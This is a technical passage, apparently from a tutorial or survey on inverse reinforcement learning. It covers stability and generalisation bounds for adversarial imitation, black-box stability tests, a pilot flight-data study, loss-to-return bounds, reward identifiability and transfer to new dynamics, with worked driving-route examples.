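Adversarial imitation trains the cost function and the policy against each other. The cost function tries to make the expert look better than the policy, and the policy tries to catch up. With linear rewards the problem is

min over θ, max over π of { ⟨θ, φ(π) − φ̂⟩ + η H(π) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² }

This objective is convex in θ and concave in the state–action frequencies that π produces. Even so, simultaneous gradient steps on both sides can make two runs drift apart. Without the entropy bonus and the penalty, each step of size α multiplies the distance between the runs by up to √(1 + α²). Over 1,000 steps, the distance can grow by a factor of about 145 with steps of size 0.1, and about 1.05 with steps of size 0.01. The penalty and the entropy bonus counteract this drift if the steps are small enough.

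Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, prove that stochastic gradient descent ascent attains optimal generalisation bounds in the convex–concave case, for both smooth and nonsmooth problems. They also give results under two weaker conditions. One is weak convexity and concavity, where adding or subtracting a quadratic restores the missing property. The other is gradient dominance, where a small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal value.

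The objective in neural adversarial imitation isn't convex–concave in the network weights. Weak convexity is plausible for smooth activations and bounded weights, but the rectified linear units in guided cost learning can create downward kinks, and adding a quadratic can't make a function with such kinks convex. Gradient dominance would rule out poor stationary points, but in practice nobody checks whether it holds.

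The theory usually assumes unbiased gradients as well. *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (2026) provides the first stability framework without that assumption. It assumes a Lipschitz-type condition on the bias and the gradient estimates, and replaces the usual bound on gradients with a bound on their mean square. The excess risk is of order 1/√n. The paper covers clipped gradients and gradients estimated from function values alone in detail. A sampled partition function also gives biased gradients, but its importance weights change exponentially with the cost, so the Lipschitz-type condition would require at least a limit on the size of the costs.

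Another difficulty, specific to imitation, is that a training example can change the data used in later updates. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, an example affects the result only through the steps that use it. In adversarial imitation, a demonstration also changes the cost, which changes the policy that generates the data for the next update. A stability bound for a fixed set of policy samples omits this effect.

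### Can experiments establish stability?

*Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) shows that refitting can establish little about an algorithm's stability, which limits its use when no proof is available. Kim and Barber rule out uniform stability as a target because it concerns every possible dataset. They use a weaker definition, which calls an algorithm stable if removing one training point has probability at most p of changing the prediction for a new point by more than a chosen amount.

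The simplest test splits the data into k separate groups, fits with and without one point in each group, and counts the large changes. Suppose we want at most a 5% chance of certifying an unstable algorithm. For a typical small p, the chance of certifying a stable one is

0.05 × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − p))^k

where p₀ is the true probability of a large change. Kim and Barber prove that no other test that treats the algorithm as a black box can do better, even with unlimited refits, unless it assumes something about the algorithm or the data. For an algorithm that never makes a large change and p = 10%, the chance is 5.6% with one group and 86% with 27. An analyst who wants to certify a fit to all the available data has only one group, and the test is then barely better than a coin that comes up "stable" 5% of the time.

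The proof uses an algorithm that is stable until a particular unobserved data point enters the training set. No experiment that leaves out this point can distinguish the algorithm from a stable one. Restricting the fitted models to linear functions barely helps, because the procedure that chooses the linear function can still behave arbitrarily.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend the result to finite data spaces and limited computation. They find that when data are scarce, the only general way to certify stability is to search nearly all the possible data values. That was feasible for the ten trips, which allow only eleven datasets. But with ten steps and four possible actions at each step, there are about a million possible demonstrations. With 50 recorded demonstrations and 1,000 refits of that size, their bound limits the chance of certifying a stable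 algorithm to about 6% at the same settings.

One option is to use an algorithm that is partly known. Luo and Barber suggest studying procedures in which a black box builds features and a simple regression uses them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to train a network's features on other data, freeze them, and fit only the last layer with a squared penalty. The bound 4B²/(λn) then applies again, where B limits the norm of the network's feature totals. It covers only the fitting of the last layer, so the features must not depend on the demonstrations.

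Refitting is still useful without a certificate. The leave-one-out error remains an unbiased estimate of the expected error when training on n − 1 demonstrations, because that theorem requires exchangeable data, not stability. A large change after removing one demonstration also proves that β is at least that large. Before interpreting the changes, the analyst should refit to the *full* data with several random seeds. If changing only the seed alters the cost function as much as removing a demonstration does, the measured changes mostly reflect the optimiser.

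### A flight-data study

Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report unusually many stability checks. They describe landing approaches using 27 states, which combine three levels each of descent rate, turning and acceleration. They fitted a reward that is linear in ten binary features to 541 expert flights, using 200 gradient steps of size 0.08 and no penalty on the weights.

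They measured stability with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the 27 states by reward. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| What changed | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Definition of an expert flight | 0.91 |
| Random starting weights (average over pairs of 15 runs) | 0.892 |
| 200 gradient steps instead of 500 | 0.818 |

The similarity of the flights may explain the first figure, even though only 6.2% of flights counted as expert under both definitions. Expert flights spent 95.4% of their time in the ideal state, and the others 92.6%. Since the method uses only average features, almost any large group of these flights should give a similar reward. A fit to the non-expert flights would be a useful control.

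The other two rows concern the optimiser. A τ of 0.818 means that about 32 of the 351 pairs of states are in opposite order, ignoring ties, so the ranking at 200 steps had not settled. At the end of training, the reported mismatch in average features was 0.056. Removing one of the 541 flights can change the expert's average features by at most about 0.005, so the optimisation error was roughly ten times as large.

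The fit was also sensitive to the learning rate, the only setting that Chen and colleagues found needed careful selection. With rates of 0.01 or less, the fit did not converge in the allotted steps, and rates of 0.15 or more changed the five highest-ranked states. We would expect this sensitivity if early stopping acts as a penalty, because the learning rate determines αT when the number of steps is fixed.

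The weights can also change while their ranking stays the same. The weight on the ideal state is 2.59 in the main fit, but between 1.57 and 1.58 in a sweep over discount factors that includes the main fit's discount factor. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The ideal state always ranks first, with two states that deviate only in descent rate close behind, and those findings seem solid. The states ranked fourth and fifth differ between the seed experiment and the discount sweep.

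None of these checks estimates the loss on a new flight. The paper's five-fold cross-validation tests the model that infers states from flight recordings, not the reward. With only 27 states, 541 leave-one-flight-out refits would take little compute, but each would need to run to convergence. Estimating the loss on a new airline's flights would require leaving out one airline at a time, but the dataset doesn't record which airline flew each flight.

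Every refit would also use the study's model of flying, in which the pilot chooses the next state and always reaches it. If a gust pushes the aircraft into a fast descent, the model treats the descent as the pilot's choice. Leaving out flights therefore can't separate the pilots' preferences from the weather on the route.

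## What a small expected loss says about behaviour

The leave-one-out error for the ten trips was 0.604. Part of that figure reflects the driver's own inconsistency, which no cost function can remove, and the rest reflects the difference between the driver and the fitted policy. For the expected loss, the split is exact:

L(θ) = η × (entropy of the expert + divergence of the learned policy from the expert)

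The first term is the causal entropy H of the expert's policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of the log ratio of each trajectory's probability under the expert's policy to its probability under the soft-optimal policy for θ.

The expert's own entropy-regularised return under θ is ⟨θ, φ_E⟩ + ηH. In their paper on fast rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this return is below the best available return J⋆(θ) by exactly η times KL, and rearranging gives the identity. They also show that KL is a sum over time steps of the divergence between the two action distributions, averaged over the states the expert visits. The loss therefore does not measure what the learned policy does in states the expert never reaches.

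In the two-route example with η = 1, a driver who takes the +1 route on 80% of trips has an entropy of 0.500. No cost function can have a lower expected loss for this driver. The fitted weight of 0.604 has an expected loss of 0.503, so it is almost as good as possible. The same weight looks very different for other drivers:

| True share of trips on the +1 route | Expected loss | Driver's entropy | KL |
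|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.322 | 0.199 | 0.123 |
| 90% | 0.382 | 0.325 | 0.057 |
| 80% | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.003 |
| 70% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.013 |
| 60% | 0.745 | 0.673 | 0.072 |

The driver with the lowest loss in the table is the one the fitted policy describes worst. Losses for different experts aren't comparable, because a predictable expert lowers the loss of almost any reasonable fit. For a single expert, entropy adds the same amount to the loss of every cost function we test, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Leave-one-out error can therefore rank cost functions, subject to sampling noise, but it can't measure how far they are from the expert unless we know how random the expert is.

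The expected loss does give an upper bound on KL. With finitely many actions the entropy is never negative, so KL is at most L(θ)/η. For the driver with a true share of 80%, the bound is 0.503 and the true KL is 0.003. Subtracting an estimate of the entropy could bring us closer to the true KL, but estimates from small samples are too low on average. For ten trips by this driver, the entropy of the observed shares averages 0.443, while the true entropy is 0.500. When eight of the ten trips are +1, the estimate is correct, but subtracting it from the leave-one-out error of 0.604 still gives a KL of 0.104, about 40 times too large. In a large state space, where the expert rarely visits the same state twice, we can't estimate the entropy at all without a model of the policy.

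### From loss to return

What usually matters is the performance gap, the expert's average true return minus that of the learned policy. Suppose that the true return of a trajectory varies over a range of size R. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most √(KL/2). It follows that

performance gap ≤ R √(KL/2)

To use this, we need the KL divergence. We can compute it from the excess loss if the model is well specified, meaning that the expert is soft-optimal for some weights in the class. The smallest possible expected loss is then η times the entropy. The excess loss is the amount above this minimum, and dividing it by η gives the KL divergence. With η = 0.1, an excess loss of 0.02 means a KL divergence of 0.2 and a gap of up to 0.32R.

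That gap is large for an excess that looks small. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05R, the excess would have to be no more than 0.0005. At an excess of 0.2, the bound reaches R and is vacuous. In the earlier example with one weight and 300 demonstrations, the fast-rate theorem limited the excess loss to about 0.009, which corresponds to a gap of up to 0.21R.

The inequality can be nearly tight. For the driver with a true share of 80%, the bound is 0.036R, and the actual gap is 0.030R if the +1 route is the better one. The bound is loose when the expert's choices have little effect on the return. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour quote a sharper bound by Foster, Block and Misra. Its leading term replaces R with the standard deviation of the return due to the expert's random choice of actions. For a deterministic expert this term is zero, and the rest of the bound is proportional to KL, up to a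 logarithmic factor, instead of to its square root.

If no weights in the class reproduce the expert's behaviour, the excess loss measures only how much worse the fitted weights are than the best weights in the class. The total divergence from the expert also includes the divergence of those best weights, which more demonstrations do not reduce.

### When the true reward is in the fitted class

There is a more direct route if the true return is ⟨θ_true, φ(τ)⟩ for some weights θ_true. The performance gap is then ⟨θ_true, φ_E − φ(π̂)⟩, so only average features matter. The optimality condition tells us that φ̂ − φ(π̂) = λθ̂, and hence

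performance gap ≤ ‖θ_true‖ (‖φ̂ − φ_E‖ + λ‖θ̂‖)

The first term in the brackets is the sampling error we bounded earlier, and the analyst can compute the second. With B = 1, 1,000 demonstrations, λ = 0.01 and fitted weights of norm 2, the gap is at most 0.13‖θ_true‖ with 95% confidence. The true return can range over 2‖θ_true‖, so this bound is about 6% of that range.

The feature bound can be small even when KL is large. Suppose a driver always keeps to the left lane, and the features don't record lanes. The fitted policy picks between two lanes with equal probability, so each choice adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to KL. After ten choices KL is at least 6.9, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound. The lane choices add no loss if the true reward doesn't depend on lanes, but if it does, the feature bound no longer applies.

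Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the corresponding result for their own estimator. Their bound contains twice the sampling error times the largest norm they allow the weights, plus η times the range of the entropy. With ten steps, four actions and η = 0.1, the entropy term can reach 1.39. They suggest shrinking η like 1/√n, which keeps the whole bound at that order. They also point out that the feature bound does not grow exponentially with the horizon, as the errors of methods that copy actions without a model of the dynamics can in the worst case. The feature bound does, however, need the right dynamics.

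In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) bound the gap in return between any policy and the optimal policy, rather than the demonstrator's, under the unknown reward. They first fix the scale of the reward, because multiplying it by a positive constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged but can make the gap any size. When the absolute values of the feature weights sum to 1, the worst case puts all the weight on one feature. If the expert is optimal, the gap is then at most the largest difference in any feature's average value between the policy being evaluated and the expert's.

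That worst case may be a reward function that the demonstrations make very unlikely. Brown and Niekum therefore sample reward functions from a Bayesian posterior, compute the policy's loss under each one, and report a high quantile with a margin for sampling error. From 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest loss is a 95% upper confidence limit for the 95th percentile. This calculation assumes the samples are independent, but successive draws from a Markov chain are not. On a grid navigation task and a driving simulation, their bounds were tighter and more accurate than the worst-case bound based on features. Their bounds depend on the prior and on the assumed model of the expert's mistakes, and a leave-one-out error could test that model.

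### Many cost functions, one behaviour

A low expected loss doesn't identify the cost function. For any function ψ of the state, potential shaping adds ψ at the current state minus the average of ψ at the next state to the reward at each step. This doesn't change the soft-optimal policy. On average, the added terms cancel along the trajectory except for ψ at the starting state, which no policy can influence, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that every reward change that preserves the soft-optimal trajectories consists of potential shaping, changes to state–action pairs that never occur, or both.

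All these reward functions have the same expected loss, so more demonstrations from the same environment can't distinguish between them. Under deterministic dynamics, the penalty selects the one with the smallest weights, and which one that is depends on the units of the features.

Suppose that the motorway in the driver's city always has a toll and the side road never does. We record the motorway and the toll as two features, each +1 or −1. Only the sum of their weights affects behaviour in this city. With eight motorway trips out of ten and λ = 0.1, the penalty makes the two weights equal. If we multiply the toll feature by ten, as a change of currency might, the toll weight becomes about 99% of the sum in the original units, which the table uses for all toll weights. The driver might in fact dislike tolls but like motorways enough to pay them.

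| | Motorway weight | Toll weight | Motorway share, home city | Expected loss, home city | Motorway share, toll-free city | Expected loss, toll-free city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, original units | 0.32 | 0.32 | 78% | 0.501 | 66% | 0.443 |
| Fit, toll × 10 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 80% | 0.500 | 50% | 0.687 |
| Possible true driver | 1.69 | −1.00 | 80% | 0.500 | 97% | 0.144 |

No realistic number of trips in the home city would show which row is right, but the differences appear as soon as the driver moves to a city without tolls.

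The ambiguity is even wider if the expert's model lacks entropy or omits a constraint. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example of each with two actions whose rewards are 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus of temperature 1, the expert takes the better action 88% of the time, and the reward difference of 2 can be calculated from that share. With a squared-norm penalty on the action probabilities instead of the bonus, the expert always takes the better action, which any reward difference of at least 1 would explain equally well.

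In the other example, the expert again has an entropy bonus, but a rule allows the better action at most 75% of the time, and the expert takes it exactly that often. An analyst who doesn't know about the rule infers a difference of 1.1 instead of 2. The resulting cost function predicts the expert perfectly while the rule is in force, but not after it is lifted.

### Transfer to new dynamics

The dynamics are different in a new city because the driver's actions lead to different states. The 2023 paper proves that, under entropy and similar regularisers, a reward function transfers exactly to every nearby set of dynamics and every constraint threshold only if the analyst has recovered it up to an added constant. The analyst can't recover it that precisely from demonstrations in one environment if the reward for every state and action is free to vary. Restricting the reward to a class of features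 can be enough, and the paper gives a rank condition for checking whether it is.

Another solution is to watch experts with the same reward in two environments. Each environment has its own set of shaping transformations, and if the two sets share only the constants, then two perfectly known policies determine the reward up to a constant. This yes-or-no condition is too weak when data are finite. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with an example that has two states, one of which gives a reward of 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in one state has a very small effect. The experts therefore act almost at random, and a reward function with the wrong sign explains both of them almost perfectly. In a third environment, where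 actions do matter, this reward function leads the agent to choose the wrong actions. The paper reports a resulting loss of return of 4.81, but a direct calculation from its printed definitions gives about 1.1, which is still a clear failure.

Their replacement for the yes-or-no condition measures the angle between the two sets of shaping transformations. (Technically it is the second principal angle, because the shared constants make the first one zero.) Suppose that each expert falls short of the best return under the learned reward by at most ε̂, which by the identity above means that η times KL is at most ε̂ in both environments. The learned reward's policy then falls short of the best true return, under *any* dynamics, by at most a constant times

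ε̂ / sin²(angle/2)

With only one expert, the guarantee covers nearby dynamics. It includes a term that grows with the distance from the original environment and does not shrink with more data.

For the two-state example with a temperature of 1, the formula for Shannon entropy multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁶ even at the most favourable angle. The paper acknowledges that its constants tend to be large and describes them as worst cases. The angle still seems to indicate how well a learned reward will transfer. In a grid world with wind, the researchers learned a reward from one expert facing a north wind and another facing an east wind. Stronger wind increased the angle, and the learned reward then transferred better both to a south wind and to a version with rearranged controls.

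If the environments matter this much, it makes sense to choose them. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick the dynamics for each demonstration from a fixed list. The learner goes through the list in turn until the estimate is reliable, then always picks the environment whose curvature H is largest relative to the curvature accumulated so far. In the toll example, the home city has curvature only along the sum of the two weights, so the learner would soon pick the toll-free city. Villin and colleagues also remove from each environment's features the directions that behaviour there can't reveal. This prevents the kind of error that gave the weather feature a weight of −1.8 after one wet trip.

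The worst loss of return over the listed environments provably shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on the number of identifiable weight directions, not on the number of listed environments. An environment outside the list has an extra error from weight directions that none of the listed environments reveals, and more demonstrations can't remove it.

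The test used random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten listed environments that differed to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.136 for the two-phase method and 0.196 for going through the list in turn. It was 0.126 for a variant that skips the first phase, which the theorem doesn't cover. With a reward learned in a single environment, the loss was 0.244, compared with 0.200 for copying the expert's actions, so a learned reward doesn't automatically transfer better than a copied policy.

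In a separate test with 100 mazes, the variant without a first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as going through the list did with 100. This variant often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. If the expert wanders at random in such a maze, that shows that all the reachable cells are equally good.

### What leaving out whole environments can test

An analyst with demonstrations from several cities can leave out one city at a time, following the earlier rule of leaving out whatever will be new in use. The analyst refits the weights on the other cities, then uses a planner for the left-out city to compute the loss there. In the toll example, leaving out the toll-free city would show that both fits predict poorly there, with expected losses of 0.443 and 0.687. To separate a failure of transfer from the driver's randomness, we can compare these losses with the held-out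 loss of a fit to trips in that city, which would approach 0.144 with enough data.

Leaving out cities tests whether the reward learned in some of the recorded cities predicts behaviour in another. If the angle matters as the 2024 paper suggests, pairs of cities with larger angles should give lower losses in the left-out cities. If Villin and colleagues are right about the irreducible error, the excess loss in some left-out cities should level off above zero as we add demonstrations from the others.

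No finite set of cities can test a guarantee for all possible dynamics. A high loss may also mean either that the driver's preferences differ between cities or that the planner's model of one city is wrong. The held-out loss measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that determines the loss of return. For the first fit in the toll-free city, the excess held-out loss is 0.30, but the fitted policy loses 0.56 in entropy-regularised return under the driver's true reward. The two quantities agree up to a constant factor when the policies are close.

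### Optimising the cost without entropy

So far the learned policy has been soft-optimal. People who use a learned cost function in a robot or route planner often drop the entropy bonus and always take the best action. The following example is derived from the two-route model.

The loss can be very stable even when the policy of a planner without entropy changes completely. Suppose 500 of 999 recorded trips took the +1 route. With η = 1 and λ = 0.1, the fitted weight is about 0.0009. If one of those 500 trips had taken the other route, the weight would be about −0.0009. The loss on any trip would change by less than 0.002, and the soft-optimal policy's share of +1 trips would fall from 50.05% to 49.95%. But a planner without entropy would always take the +1 route with the first weight and never with the second.

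Entropy prevents the jump by limiting how fast probabilities can change. Under deterministic dynamics, a change of size r in the weights multiplies the probability of any trajectory by a factor of at most e^(2Br/η). At η = 1, the change in probability is negligible here. If we keep the same two weights but plan with η = 0.001, the shares are 86% and 14%.

The guarantees for policies in the 2023 paper depend on η in a similar way. If the policy's regularised return is within ε of the expert's, the absolute differences between their action probabilities, summed over actions and averaged over the states the expert visits, come to at most √(2ε/η). With five features of size at most 1 and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, about 17,000 demonstrations guarantee ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence. The bound is then 0.45 for η = 1 and 1.41 for η = 0.1, on a scale where 2 means no overlap.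 As η approaches zero, the bound rises above 2 and no longer rules anything out.

The jump does little harm if the true return is linear in the same features and the learned weights are close to the true ones. The policy that is best for θ̂ then falls short of the best true return by at most 2B‖θ_true − θ̂‖, with or without entropy. The policy jumps only between actions that are nearly tied under the learned weights, but those actions may differ in ways the features don't record. If the side road passes a school, for example, switching to it because of one trip is a serious change, but the loss doesn't measure it.

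Dropping the entropy also invalidates the conversion from loss to return. The driver takes the side road on 20% of trips, so a planner that never takes it has an infinite KL divergence. The planner's return may be higher than the driver's if those trips were mistakes, or lower if the driver had an unrecorded reason for them.

We can use the stability derivation to check that leaving out any one demonstration won't change which action is best. If B also bounds the feature totals from any step to the end, removing one demonstration changes the difference in value between two actions by at most 4B²/(λn), the same as the bound on β. An action whose value exceeds the next best by more than this limit therefore stays the best whichever demonstration we leave out. With 1,000 trips, 80% of them on the +1 route, the gap is 1.21 and the limit is 0.04. In the example with 999 trips, the gap is only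 0.002.
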